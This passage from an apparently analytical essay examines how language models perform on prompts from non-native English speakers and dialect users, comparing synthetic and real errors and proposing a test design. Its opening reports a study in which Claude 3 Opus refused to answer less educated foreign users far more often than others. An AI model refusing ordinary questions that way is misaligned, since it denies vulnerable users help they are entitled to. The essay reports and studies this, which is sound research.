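Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, came closer to this design. They put a short first-person biography before standard multiple-choice questions and told the model only to pick one of the answers. The questions never changed, so trouble understanding them could not explain a lower score. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B scored lower on the misconception questions in TruthfulQA when the biography described someone who spoke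 poor English.

On science questions, Claude 3 Opus scored 95.6% without a user biography, 91.7% when the biography described an American with little education, and 69.3% when it described an Iranian with little education. Across the experiments, Claude 3 Opus declined to answer less educated foreign users almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.6% without a biography. But GPT-4 scored between 95% and 97% on the science questions in all three conditions, and Llama 3 did better on TruthfulQA with the Iranian biography than without one.

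GPT-4 wrote most of the biographies, from instructions to describe someone "very uneducated" who "speaks poor English", and few users would introduce themselves that way. But some chatbots store facts about the user from earlier conversations, so a learner could get a worse answer even to a question in perfect English. A prompt's wording can also suggest who wrote it. When Reusens and colleagues asked models in the preprint to guess whether a writer was a native speaker, the GPT models cited grammatical errors and awkward phrasing. A test that adds errors to isolated questions may capture some of the effect of such guesses, but can't separate it from difficulty understanding the text.

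### Real requests in machine-written English

Zhou and colleagues took their writing requests from WildChat and ShareLM, two collections of real conversations with chatbots. They kept only the first message of each conversation and chose five kinds of task: producing an argument or summary, editing a text, personal writing such as emails, translation, and fiction. They then used the language model Qwen3-32B to translate the Chinese requests into English at set levels of five qualities. The resulting dataset, FABLE, contains 190,911 English prompts.

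| Quality | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Content | Relevance and development of ideas |
| Organization | Order, coherence and paragraphs |
| Vocabulary | Range and choice of words |
| Language Use | Grammar and sentence structure |
| Mechanics | Spelling, punctuation, capital letters and formatting |

The qualities come from a scale for grading essays by learners of English, and each has four levels. For each request, the researchers produced ten versions with random combinations of levels and four with every quality at the same level. A version at the lowest level begins, "Your foreign friend want to introduce Chinese food to classmate".

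The 34 open-weight models all answered the same 5,000 prompts. A judge model then rated each response from 1 to 5. It compared the response with a fluent translation of the original request, not with the version that the tested model had received. Zhou and colleagues estimated the effect of each quality with a regression:

$$\text{rating} = b_0 + b_1\,\text{Content} + b_2\,\text{Vocabulary} + b_3\,\text{Language Use} + b_4\,\text{Mechanics} + b_5 \log_{10}(\text{size}) + \text{controls}$$

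The four quality terms are the prompt's levels on those qualities, and size is the model's number of parameters in billions. Each coefficient from $b_1$ to $b_5$ is the change in the rating when the term it multiplies rises by one and the others stay the same. The rating is 0.04 to 0.14 points higher for each one-level rise in a quality, and about 0.21 points higher for a model ten times as large.

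By this equation, raising one quality by one level adds as much to the score as making the model 1.5 to 4.6 times as large. Raising all four qualities by one level would add 0.26 to 0.46 points, more than making the model ten times as large would add. These effects are modest on a five-point scale, but someone with weak English is likely to be weak in several qualities at once.

The regression controls for model family, prompt length and response length. Controlling for response length could hide part of the harm. If a poor prompt leads to a shorter, less useful response, the regression may attribute the lower rating to the response's length instead of the prompt.

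#### Surface errors and higher-level weaknesses

Zhou and colleagues conclude that surface mistakes contribute less to the disadvantage than weaknesses in vocabulary and text structure. Their response-quality results don't really support this, because Mechanics, which consists of surface features, had a larger effect than Vocabulary.

Organization is missing from this regression because it was too closely related to the other qualities. The researchers measured the overlap with the variance inflation factor:

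$$\text{VIF} = \frac{1}{1 - R^2}$$

Here $R^2$ is the share of the variation in Organization that the other variables in the regression can predict. The VIF was above 5, so the other variables could predict more than 80% of that variation, and the regression could not have estimated a separate effect for Organization very precisely. A smaller analysis of pairs of requests with similar meanings did include Organization, but its effect was close to zero, while better Mechanics was still associated with better responses.

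The conclusion fits better with another part of the study, which compared the writing in the prompts and the responses. Across the 34 models, prompts with more errors did not consistently produce responses with more errors. But responses tended to have weaker content, organization and vocabulary when the prompts did. Someone who asks for help with an email in a disorganized prompt with little detail may therefore get an email with perfect spelling but the same weaknesses.

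The evidence for this mirroring comes from only three models, Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B, none of which is among the 34. That analysis also includes all five qualities together, and they overlap, so it may be hard to tell which one the responses reflect. The choice of tasks may matter too, because a translation or an edited text is supposed to stay close to what the user supplied, and a badly organized original will often lead to a badly organized response.

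Evidence from real use is suggestive but has a similar problem. Downes quotes a report on the use of Claude, *The Anthropic Economic Index Report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, January 2026), as finding a "very high correlation between human and AI education", meaning the level of education reflected in prompts and responses. But advanced questions usually need advanced answers, so the two would be correlated even if the quality of the user's writing had no effect on the response.

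#### What low Content removes

The effect of Content needs a separate check, because a prompt with poor content may be a different request. At the lowest level, the instructions to the translating model called for ideas that are "vague, off-topic, or insufficient to evaluate". If the translator therefore left out the purpose of an email, no model could restore it. The judge would still see the purpose in the fluent translation and might lower the rating. A real user who left out the same detail would also get a worse email, but this would not show that the model handles non-native English badly.

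Zhou and colleagues checked for lost meaning by having people rate how well 100 translations kept the original intent. The average rating was 4.13 out of 5. The ratings had a correlation of only −0.11 with the Content level in the instructions, which is about what chance could produce in a sample of this size. Low Content is therefore unlikely to have a strong tendency to remove meaning. But some translations lost information, and even a few seriously damaged requests could affect a difference as small as 0.14 points. Repeating the regression with only the translations that people judged complete would show how much of the effect remains.

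#### How real the English is

The requests in FABLE are real, but their English wording comes from a translator. Zhou and colleagues say that they did not try to reproduce every pattern in non-native writing, and they did not match the errors to a corpus of English by Chinese speakers. Qualities such as vocabulary and spelling also can't vary independently. Asking the translator for better vocabulary led to more apparent spelling errors, perhaps because the checker did not recognize rarer words.

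A Chinese speaker writing in English may also ask for something simpler than they would in Chinese. FABLE keeps the original Chinese request, so it can't show what a learner would leave out or avoid. The researchers also removed the shortest 5% of prompts and kept only 30% of those under 30 tokens, because fluency is hard to judge in a very short text. Short requests are therefore rarer in FABLE than in the conversations it came from.

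The results varied by type of writing. In fiction, richer vocabulary in the prompt was associated with slightly worse responses. In translation, grammar and mechanics made little difference. A tester who wants to know how well a model helps people write work emails should therefore test it on emails rather than rely on an average over all writing tasks.

### Choosing a different instruction

Users who write correct English can still get different results because they phrase their instructions differently. In translation tests by Schmidtová and colleagues, phrasing had a larger effect than most realistic errors. They took four instructions from systems in a 2024 translation competition and tested each on 500 passages in three language pairs. The best instruction for one model could be the worst for another. GPT-4o-mini tended to do well with an instruction that used headings marked with "###",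 but the other models often copied parts of it into their output.

The instruction also affects how much errors lower translation quality. The table shows the correlation between translation quality and the similarity of the altered instruction to the original. A positive value means that quality tended to fall as errors became more severe.

| Errors added | With headings | Long and detailed | Short, with labels | Short and plain |
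|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random letter changes | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Realistic misspellings | 0.71 | 0.58 | −0.01 | 0.67 |
| Beginners' phrasing | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.30 | −0.67 |
| Misspellings and beginners' phrasing | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.14 |

With the short, plain instruction, the translations tended to improve as the phrasing became more like a beginner's. The researchers suggest that the original instruction was poor, so changing it could help. A tester who used only this instruction might conclude that beginners' phrasing helps a model, while one who used the long instruction would conclude the opposite.

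These correlations measure how consistently quality falls as errors increase, not how much it falls. Quality could drop by a tiny amount with every added error and still give a correlation close to 1. The table is therefore better evidence about whether the pattern depends on the instruction than about which errors do the most harm.

Models often produced a translation even when people could hardly read the instructions, probably because the language names and the text to translate stayed intact. A request for advice or a complaint letter may have no such parts, so the same amount of error could do more harm.

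Schmidtová and colleagues generated all the errors because real examples were hard to find. Their study therefore can't show whether learners choose worse instructions than fluent speakers do. If they do, a test that adds errors to a fixed instruction will underestimate the difference between the two groups. If learners prefer short, simple instructions that happen to work well, the test may overestimate the difference.

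### Finding prompts for a current test

Perhaps no published study has yet tested the leading models of late 2026 on prompts that L2 speakers wrote themselves. *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos* included GPT-5.2 but used questions rewritten by Trans-EnV. FABLE covers recent open models but doesn't use real learners' English.

Some suitable prompts already exist. *Discovering Self-Regulated Learning Patterns in Chatbot-Powered Education Environment* (2025) describes RECIPE4U, a dataset of 1,913 prompts that 212 university students wrote to a chatbot based on GPT-3.5. The students used it as a writing tutor during a seven-week course in English as a foreign language. The requests are real, but they all concern English essays and have no fixed correct answers. A tester would therefore have to rate new models' responses, and a language model used as the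 judge could add its own biases.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), a larger collection of conversations, is less useful for this purpose. It covers people born in 75 countries and records how fluent they are in English. But the researchers accepted only participants who said they were fluent, so the dataset leaves out most of the learners a tester would want to study.

Real prompts can also differ from synthetic ones in length and sentence structure. *The Coverage Illusion* (2026) compared 1,000 real queries to a Danish search system with questions that language models had generated. The real queries had a median length of 5.5 words, compared with 14 for the synthetic conversational questions, and only 21% of the real queries were well-formed sentences. The Danish users were not a sample of language learners, and people may write more to a chatbot than to a search system. Still, inserting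 realistic learner errors into complete questions could produce text that looks little like what users type.

A tester who can recruit writers could improve on Reusens and colleagues' design. The writers should include people at levels A and B, and each should get a goal described in their first language so that they don't copy English phrases from the instructions. An editor could then correct the spelling and grammar of each prompt without adding information or changing its structure. The difference in a model's scores between the original and corrected prompts would show the effect of the errors. Any remaining gap between the corrected prompts and those of fluent speakers would reflect other differences, such as what the writers included and how they organized it. The tester should keep prompts that miss the goal altogether and report their share for each group.

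## Measuring the difference between synthetic and real results

Language models appear to lose about one percentage point of accuracy when second-language speakers write the prompts, and about 15 when a program imitates such writers. In the 2024 preprint of a study by Reusens and colleagues, five models averaged 86.6% on objective tasks for native writers and 85.8% for non-native ones. The published version compares non-native writers with Western native ones and reports a loss of 1.4 points. In *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos*, GPT-5.2 scored 85.7% on the original MMLU questions and an average of 70.4% on versions in the simulated English of eight first-language groups.

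Both figures could be right, because the studies differ in much more than who wrote the English. Testers have to find out which of those differences affect the scores before they can tell what a synthetic score implies for real learners.

### Possible explanations

Proficiency might explain the gap between the synthetic and real results, since most of the non-native writers rated their English as advanced, while Liu and colleagues simulated beginners. But proficiency made little difference in the original Trans-EnV results. On every benchmark that Lee and colleagues rewrote, the models' average score was at most about three points higher at level B than at level A. Perhaps intermediate English is almost as hard for models as beginners' English. The scores would also be this close if most of the loss came from damage that the rewriting does at both levels.

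That damage could explain much of the loss, since some rewritten questions seem impossible to answer. Neither Lee and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues report having people try to answer them.

Filtering may also contribute to the difference. Reusens and colleagues removed invalid prompts, including those from people who had misunderstood the task. This could have hidden some failures, especially for beginners, who probably write more such prompts. Trans-EnV drops questions whose vocabulary it can't simplify, so the original and rewritten scores may cover different questions.

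The baselines also differ. Reusens and colleagues compared non-native speakers with native speakers, who also make typing errors and write ambiguous prompts. Liu and colleagues compared rewritten questions with edited benchmark text. A model might answer a learner's prompt only slightly less well than a native speaker's, but much less well than a corrected version of the same prompt.

Finally, the two studies share no models or test questions. With so many differences, no reanalysis of the published scores can show how much each one contributes.

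### Studies with both real and synthetic input

A few studies have tested the same system on both synthetic and real errors. *NoiseQA* (Ravichander, Dalmia and colleagues, 2021) used 1,190 questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark. To imitate typing errors, a program replaced a letter in about a quarter of the words with one from a neighbouring key. To collect real errors, three people retyped the questions without seeing what they typed, so they could not correct it. The study also tested speech-recognition transcripts of the questions, read aloud either by a synthetic voice or by people.

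Synthetic typing errors did more harm than real ones, lowering RoBERTa's F1 score by 7.5 points compared with 1.1. For speech, the synthetic version did less harm, with a loss of 3.0 points compared with 10.8 for real voices.

Much of the typing difference comes from the number of errors. The program changed 23.9% of the words, while people changed 7.4%. If harm is proportional to the edit rate, synthetic slips at the human rate would have lowered RoBERTa's score by about 2.3 points, which would remove most of the gap. The same adjustment for BERT gives a loss of 3.4 points, close to the 2.8 it lost on real typing errors. Speech is different because the recognition errors in human recordings were both more numerous and more harmful per word.

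Real users can also behave differently from simulated ones during a conversation. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) studied τ-Bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles requests from a customer, normally played by a language model. In the study, people played the customer in 18 of the benchmark's retail tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. The agent completed 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for AAVE speakers. The difference remained significant after the researchers adjusted for age, education and experience with AI, but it may not be due to dialect alone, since people also vary in how closely they follow task instructions.

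The simulated customers' average was 50% by design, because the researchers chose three tasks at each of six success rates from 0 to 100%. That nearly matches the result for Standard English speakers, but the match disappears when the tasks are separated by difficulty. For US participants as a whole, the agent completed 30.8% of the tasks that had always failed with simulated customers, and only 39.0% of those that had succeeded 60% of the time. Seshadri and colleagues summarised the mismatch as

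$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_i w_i\,\lvert s_i^{\text{human}} - s_i^{\text{simulated}}\rvert$$

$s_i$ is the success rate at difficulty level $i$, and $w_i$ is that level's share of the human attempts. The error was 11.7 points for Standard English speakers and 20.3 for AAVE speakers. Some of this error is probably due to chance, because the researchers set each task's difficulty from only five simulated runs, and a task that fails in all five may succeed in a sixth. Replacing the human attempts with a second set of simulated runs would show how much of the error is due to chance.

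The table puts these results together. For AAVE, the synthetic figure is GPT-4o-mini's loss on MMLU when Multi-VALUE's grammar rules rewrote the questions.

| Input | Loss with real input (points) | Loss with synthetic input (points) | Same tasks and model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner English | 0.8 | 15.3 | No |
| AAVE | 11.2 | 2.3 | No |
| Typing slips | 1.1 | 7.5 | Yes |
| Speech | 10.8 | 3.0 | Yes |

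Synthetic tests can therefore err in either direction, and a tester can't correct a synthetic score by multiplying it by a fixed factor.

### Three versions of each prompt

The following design would separate the explanations, though it is a proposal and not an established method. Each item starts with a prompt that a second-language speaker wrote for a task with a known answer. The tester then writes two more versions of the prompt, as in this invented example.

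| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| User's own wording | If train is leaving at 9:40 and travel takes 85 minutes, when I arrive? |
| Human rendering in Standard English | If the train leaves at 9:40 and the journey takes 85 minutes, when do I arrive? |
| Synthetic version of that rendering | If the train leave at 9:40 and journey takes 85 minute, when do I arriving? |

The human editor makes the fewest changes that produce Standard English, without knowing the target answer. Both constraints make it harder to add missing information by accident. If the wording is ambiguous, the tester can ask the writer what they meant. The program then adds errors to the edited prompt, using an error profile for writers with the same first language and proficiency. In the example, the two non-standard versions each need four corrections.

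Let $H$ be a model's accuracy on the human renderings, $R$ its accuracy on the real prompts and $S$ its accuracy on the synthetic ones. Then

$$\text{real loss} = H - R \qquad \text{synthetic loss} = H - S$$

$$\text{synthetic–real gap} = (H - S) - (H - R) = R - S$$

A positive gap means that the synthetic test overstates the harm. Because $H$ cancels out, the tester could calculate the gap without scoring the human renderings. However, the tester would then not know whether a gap of three points came from losses of 1 and 4 or of 12 and 15.

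All three versions have the same task, content and model, so those can't explain a gap. To test proficiency, the tester recruits writers at levels A, B and C. If proficiency explains the puzzle, the loss on real text should be much larger at level A than at level C, and the gap should be small at every level. To test filtering, the tester keeps every prompt and marks the ones a stricter study would have discarded. Adding a Trans-EnV rewrite of each human rendering as a fourth version would show how far the program's results differ from the writers' own.

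The edit rate should match for each prompt as well as on average, because real errors cluster in some people's writing. The position of the errors matters too. *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro, 2025) replaced the passages in reading tests with other versions from Wikipedia's edit histories. The sentence containing the answer was unchanged in 34.5% of cases where the replacement made at least one model go from right to wrong, compared with 71.5% of cases where every model stayed right. A program could match a learner's edit rate and still change the important words more often.

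#### Translating dialect

The standard version of a dialect speaker's prompt is a translation, because the original sentences contain no errors to correct. Someone who speaks both varieties should write it, since an editor who knows only Standard English might "correct" habitual "be" to "is" and change the meaning. The translator should also keep a casual prompt casual, or the comparison will measure formality along with dialect.

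The tester matches the number and type of dialect features rather than an edit rate. If the speaker left out "is" once and used no other feature, the synthetic version should do the same. A translation can sound slightly unnatural, which would make the standard score too low and hide some of the real loss. Having a second bilingual speaker translate some of the prompts would show how much the score depends on the translator.

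### Checking that people can answer

A model should not lose credit for failing a question that nobody could answer. *Penalizing Confident Predictions on Largely Perturbed Inputs Does Not Improve Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) reports that people had an F1 score of 91.2 on ordinary reading questions, but only 28.1 after a program deleted the function words (such as articles and prepositions) and 10.8 when the words were in random order. Learners don't leave out every function word, but a program that applies an omission wherever it fits comes closer to deleting them all.

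Automatic checks are weaker evidence. Wu and colleagues kept an altered passage only if it still contained the original answer. This rules out some broken questions, but a passage can still contain the answer's words when it no longer supports that answer.

For the three-version design, two people should answer each synthetic question without seeing the other versions, and a third should settle disagreements. Different people should answer the human renderings for comparison, since readers also get clean questions wrong. Specialist questions need a different check because a reader may understand the question but not know the answer. For these, one person can rewrite the synthetic version in Standard English, and an expert can judge whether the rewrite has the same answer as the original.

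Discarding every question that most people answer incorrectly can remove many good questions from a test. In *The Sensitivity of Language Models and Humans to Winograd Schema Perturbations*, Abdou, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020) asked crowdworkers what a pronoun referred to in altered sentences. The majority vote was wrong on 99 of them. Three linguistics graduate students then tried those 99, found 10 too ambiguous, and answered 67 of the other 89 correctly.

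If people can't answer the synthetic version of an item, the tester should report the results both with that item and with all three of its versions removed. Prompts that people can't answer in the user's own wording should stay in the main result, because a real user would have sent them.

### Separating wording from chance

Models often choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a right answer once and a wrong one the next time. If a model answers a question correctly on 90% of runs, two runs with identical wording will produce one right and one wrong answer 18% of the time. Liu and colleagues used a temperature (the setting that controls this randomness) of 1.0, which allows substantial variation. Setting it to zero doesn't always make the results consistent. In a pilot for a 2026 study of Japanese emails, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4-mini gave different ratings on repeated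 runs at zero temperature, and the researchers excluded both.

The tester should therefore run each version several times, perhaps five, and average the scores. Comparing two sets of runs on the same human renderings shows how much the results differ when the wording stays the same. A second human rendering of each prompt adds another baseline, because paraphrasing can also change a model's answers.

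The synthetic version also depends on chance, since the program could have put its errors elsewhere. To account for this, Schmidtová and colleagues made 20 versions of each instruction at every setting of their spelling-error programs. Testing several versions of each prompt prevents one unlucky deletion from determining the result.

Running a model more times is no substitute for testing it on prompts from more writers. Reusens and colleagues ran each model three times, and the standard deviation of GPT-4o's accuracy on objective tasks rounded to zero for both native and non-native speakers. The model's average was therefore stable for those prompts, but it could have changed by more if different people had written them.

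### Scoring without penalising the writer

For questions with a fixed answer, the score should depend only on whether the answer is correct. A reply in the wrong format may be inconvenient, but testers should count formatting errors separately. When Schmidtová and colleagues tested models as translation judges, they gave a score of zero whenever a model's rating was in the wrong format, so a formatting problem could look like poor judgement.

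Answers to open-ended requests need a judge, and a language model in that role may react to the user's English. *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (Orita, Ogawa and Kawahara, August 2026) found evidence of a similar effect in Japanese. The study used emails by learners of Japanese from five first-language backgrounds, and native speakers' rewrites of them. The emails asked for a recommendation letter or a deadline extension, or declined a request. 1,536 native speakers each read one email and rated its writer on five-point scales. Six language models rated both versions in 145 pairs, with no information about who had written them.

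The human raters scored the learners 1.11 points lower on fluency, 0.57 lower on status (such as intelligence and competence) and 0.49 lower on solidarity (such as warmth and trustworthiness). All six models also rated the learners lower on all three. GPT-5.4 rated them 0.95 points lower on fluency and 0.62 lower on status, where its gap was slightly larger than that of the human raters.

The learners' emails probably were less fluent, so a lower fluency rating is not necessarily biased. Judging the writers less competent or trustworthy is harder to defend when the two emails say the same thing. Some of the difference may come from politeness or tone, which the native speakers may have changed while rewriting.

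The models' written explanations mentioned competence in at most 11% of cases, so testers who read a judge's reasons may not notice that it has marked the writer down. The models' ratings also differed significantly by the learners' first language in 17 of 18 comparisons, while the human ratings did not. A judge with that tendency could create apparent differences between, for example, Korean and Spanish speakers even if the tested model served both equally well.

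Orita and colleagues asked for ratings of the writer, not of a chatbot's reply, so their results don't show that judges mark down replies to learners. A tester can check whether they do by pairing one reply with each of the three prompts and asking the judge to rate it each time. Since the reply is identical, any consistent difference in the ratings comes from the judge.

Showing the judge only the human rendering avoids the problem. Zhou and colleagues did something similar by giving their judge a fluent translation of each request. But an editor may have made an ambiguous request clearer, and the judge will then penalise a reply that followed the user's actual words. People should also rate a sample of the replies. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the judge's scores correlated at 0.55 with the average human score on 100 replies, so the judge could still be biased by a few tenths of a point.

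### A worked example

Suppose a model answers 1,000 learners' prompts in all three versions. For simplicity, the tester counts the majority answer from five runs as the model's answer. The table gives invented results for each combination of right and wrong answers.

| Human rendering | User's wording | Synthetic version | Number of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 800 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 60 |
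| Right | Wrong | Right | 25 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 15 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 14 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 11 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 69 |

Adding up the rows gives 90% accuracy on the human renderings, 88% on the users' wording and 85% on the synthetic versions. The real loss is 2 points, the synthetic loss is 5, and the gap is 3.

McNemar's test shows whether such a difference could easily be chance. It uses only the pairs in which the model is right on one version and wrong on the other. If $b$ pairs favour one version and $c$ favour the other, the test statistic is

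$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b - c)^2}{b + c}$$

A statistic above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time if the two versions were equally hard. For the real loss, 40 answers went from right to wrong in the user's wording and 20 went from wrong to right, so the statistic is $20^2/60$, or 6.7. For the gap, 66 prompts were answered correctly only in the user's wording and 36 only in the synthetic version, which gives 8.8. Both differences are statistically significant.

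Now suppose that people can't answer 30 of the synthetic questions. The model got 25 of these right in the other two versions and 5 wrong in all three. Without those 30 questions, the real loss is 2.1 points, the synthetic loss is 2.6 and the gap is 0.5. Damaged questions would then explain most of the original gap, and the rest would be too small to distinguish from zero.

The table also shows that the two tests find mostly different failures. Among prompts that the model answered correctly in the human rendering, the user's wording caused 40 failures and the synthetic version caused 75. Only 15 prompts failed in both. That is more than the three or so we would expect if the failures were unrelated, but the synthetic test still missed 25 of the 40 real failures. A developer who fixed only the failures in the synthetic test could leave most of the learners' problems in place.

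### Ranking models

A synthetic test with the wrong average could still be useful for choosing between models. As a small check of this, the table shows how many F1 points each model lost in Ravichander and colleagues' results. BiDAF is an older reading-comprehension model, and BiDAF-ELMo is an improved version of it.

| Model | Synthetic typing slips | Real typing slips | Synthetic voice | Real voices |
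|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 7.5 | 1.1 | 3.0 | 10.8 |
| BiDAF-ELMo | 11.6 | 2.1 | 5.1 | 12.9 |
| BiDAF | 14.2 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 14.3 |
| BERT | 11.0 | 2.8 | 7.6 | 17.5 |

For speech, the synthetic and real losses rank the models in the same order, even though the synthetic losses are much smaller than the real ones. For typing, only BERT and BiDAF-ELMo change places. Four models are too few to generalise from, but the result shows that a test can rank models well and still give a poor estimate of how much performance they lose.

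Larger studies of image recognition are less encouraging. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 models and found that robustness to synthetic changes, such as added noise, at best weakly predicted robustness to natural variation between sets of photographs. The kind of change may matter, as *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) cites evidence that robustness to synthetic blur does predict robustness to real blur. By analogy, synthetic article errors may be better than random typos at predicting how models handle real article errors.

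Taori and colleagues also show why a tester shouldn't rank models by their scores on altered inputs alone. Suppose one model drops from 80% to 75% and another from 90% to 76%. The second scores higher on the altered inputs but loses almost three times as much. The researchers therefore measure "effective robustness":

$$\rho = \text{acc}_{\text{altered}} - \beta(\text{acc}_{\text{standard}})$$

Here $\beta$ is the altered-input accuracy that ordinary models with the same standard accuracy typically achieve. A language tester could calculate each model's $\rho$ once with the users' wording and once with the synthetic versions, then check whether the two sets of values rank the models in the same order. Estimating $\beta$ requires results from many models, so if only a few are available, it is safer to report each model's standard accuracy and both losses.

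### How many prompts the test needs

The sample size depends on the difference the tester wants to detect, $d$, and on the share of pairs in which the model is right on one version and wrong on the other, $\psi$. For McNemar's test at the 5% significance level, an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power) requires about

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{\psi} + 0.84\sqrt{\psi - d^2}\right)^2}{d^2}$$

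| Difference to detect | Pairs that disagree | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 6% | about 4,700 |
| 2 points | 6% | about 1,200 |
| 10 points | 20% | about 155 |

A loss as large as the one under Trans-EnV would thus be easy to confirm, but confirming a loss of one point takes thousands of prompts. In the worked example, detecting a gap of half a point would take about 25,000 pairs if 8% of them disagreed. Random variation between runs raises $\psi$ and therefore the number of prompts needed, which is another reason to combine several runs.

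These figures are correct only if the pairs are independent, but prompts by the same person tend to have the same problems. If each person writes $m$ prompts and the results for one person's prompts have a correlation of $r$, the tester should multiply the sample size by $1 + (m - 1)r$. With 20 prompts per person and a correlation of 0.05, the tester needs about 9,200 pairs from 460 writers, instead of 4,700 pairs.

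A much smaller study could still help resolve the puzzle. Suppose a tester collects 200 prompts, each from a different beginner, and measures a loss of one point, with 10% of the pairs disagreeing. The margin of error would be about 4.4 points in either direction, which is too wide to show any loss but narrow enough to rule out a loss of 15 points for those writers and tasks.

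## Training on synthetic errors and checking the gain on real text

Developers also use synthetic errors as training data, and this gives another way to check whether the errors resemble real ones. If they do, a model that learns to handle them should also improve on text that people wrote. To compare studies, it helps to calculate how much of the lost performance the training recovers:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{T_{\text{errors}} - O_{\text{errors}}}{O_{\text{clean}} - O_{\text{errors}}}$$

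Here $O$ is the ordinary model's score on clean text or text with errors, and $T$ is the score of the model trained on synthetic errors. A gain can also come from the extra training itself, so a careful study includes a model with the same amount of extra training on clean text.

### Misspellings in translation

The first results were discouraging. Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, trained systems to translate French, German and Czech talks into English. They altered the training text in four ways: swapping two neighbouring letters, shuffling the middle of a word, shuffling the whole word, and replacing a letter with one from a neighbouring key. They then tested the systems on real misspellings and wrong word forms, taken from Wikipedia edits for French, learners' essays for Czech, and both for German. A program replaced every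 word for which it had a recorded error. This changed 40% to 51% of the test words, so the errors did not appear at their natural frequency.

Training on one kind of synthetic error seldom helped with real ones. The French system trained on keyboard errors scored 38.9 BLEU on new keyboard errors but 16.9 on real errors, slightly less than the 17.4 of a system trained on clean text. Belinkov and Bisk read about 40 of the German errors to find out why. About a third spelled the word as it sounds and another third left out a letter, and none of their four error-generating programs produced either kind of error.

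*Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues, 2019) added the missing operations. It left 60% of the training words unchanged and altered the rest by deleting, inserting, replacing or swapping letters, in equal proportions. The table shows the share of the lost BLEU score that each kind of training recovered on test text with as many real errors as possible.

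| Source language | Belinkov and Bisk, best synthetic training | Belinkov and Bisk, training on real errors | Karpukhin and colleagues, synthetic training |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 5% | 74% | 28% |
| German | 8% | 99% | 50% |
| Czech | 0% | 72% | 21% |

The two studies used different translation systems, so the columns aren't strictly comparable. But Karpukhin and colleagues also removed one operation at a time. Without deletions, the German score fell from 23.3 to 15.0, close to the 12.5 of the system trained on clean text. Removing swaps made almost no difference. The drop without deletions fits the finding that people often leave out letters.

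The test favored training on real errors, which scored far better, because the training and test errors came from the same lists. The German list covered only 1,344 words, so the system had already seen many of the exact misspellings in the test. Training on real errors also lowered the German score on clean text from 34.8 to 25.8, while training on the mixture of letter changes lowered clean-text scores by less than one point in every language.

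Training on random letter changes helped least with the Czech errors, which came from learners. Czech learners often choose the wrong ending, and random letter changes seldom turn one correct ending into another. The Czech test also contained fewer errors, so the languages aren't exactly comparable. The gains were also small at lower error rates. When 2% to 3% of the words were wrong, the training added 0.2 BLEU points for German and 1.2 for French. At 1.6%, the Czech score fell by 0.1. Spelling errors are even rarer in FCE exam answers, so similar training might barely change an English learner's results.

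Karpukhin and colleagues found no clear gain on Reddit posts to which they had added no errors. The French-to-English score rose from 23.6 to 24.1, and the English-to-French score fell from 21.1 to 20.6. They suggest that spelling errors are a small part of what makes these posts unusual. The posts also contain new words, emoticons and informal grammar, and a model that has learned to repair missing letters may still not recognise "catho" as short for "catholique".

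### Wrong word endings

#### Training against Morpheus

In *It's Morphin' Time!*, Tan and colleagues used their attack on word endings to create training data. Attacking every training question would have taken too long, so they counted the endings in the attacks that had already succeeded on the test questions. They then made four altered copies of every training question, choosing endings at random in proportion to those counts, and trained the model on the copies and the originals for one epoch (one pass through the data).

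| SpanBERT's F1 score on answerable questions | Before training | After one epoch |
|---|---|---|
| Clean questions | 88.5 | 86.8 |
| Questions from the original attack | 69.5 | 85.2 |
| Questions from a new attack on the trained model | 69.5 | 82.8 |

The loss under attack fell from 21.5% of the clean score to 4.7%, even when Morpheus searched again for the trained model's weaknesses. The model had clearly learned to handle wrong endings, but Tan and colleagues tested no learner text. Morpheus generated every altered question in the test, and the training used the mix of endings that had worked on those same test questions.

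The trained model might even do worse than the original on learners' questions. It scores 1.7 points lower on clean questions, so training could help only if learners' errors lowered the original model's score by at least that much. Even a random ending on every noun, verb and adjective lowered the original's score by only 3.6 points. Learners get far fewer endings wrong, so their errors probably lower it by much less than 1.7 points. Training for another three epochs reduced the drop on clean questions to 0.6 points overall, but did not reduce it on the answerable ones. In English-to-French translation, the same method cut the loss under a new attack from 56% to 21%, but lowered the clean score by 3.3 BLEU points.

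#### Separating the word from its ending

In *Mind Your Inflections!*, Tan and colleagues changed the model's input instead. Their method, Base-Inflection Encoding (BITE), processes a sentence before the tokenizer does:

1. Software labels each word's part of speech.
2. It replaces every inflected noun, verb or adjective with its base form, so "took", "taking" and "taken" all become "take".
3. It adds a symbol for the grammatical form, such as past tense, after the base.
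4. The ordinary tokenizer turns the result into tokens.

BITE encodes a word's ending as a separate symbol, so a wrong ending changes only that symbol and the model still receives the usual token for the word itself. Under the Morpheus attack, BERT scored 71.3 on answerable questions with BITE and 61.4 without it. On clean text, it scored about 74.5 either way.

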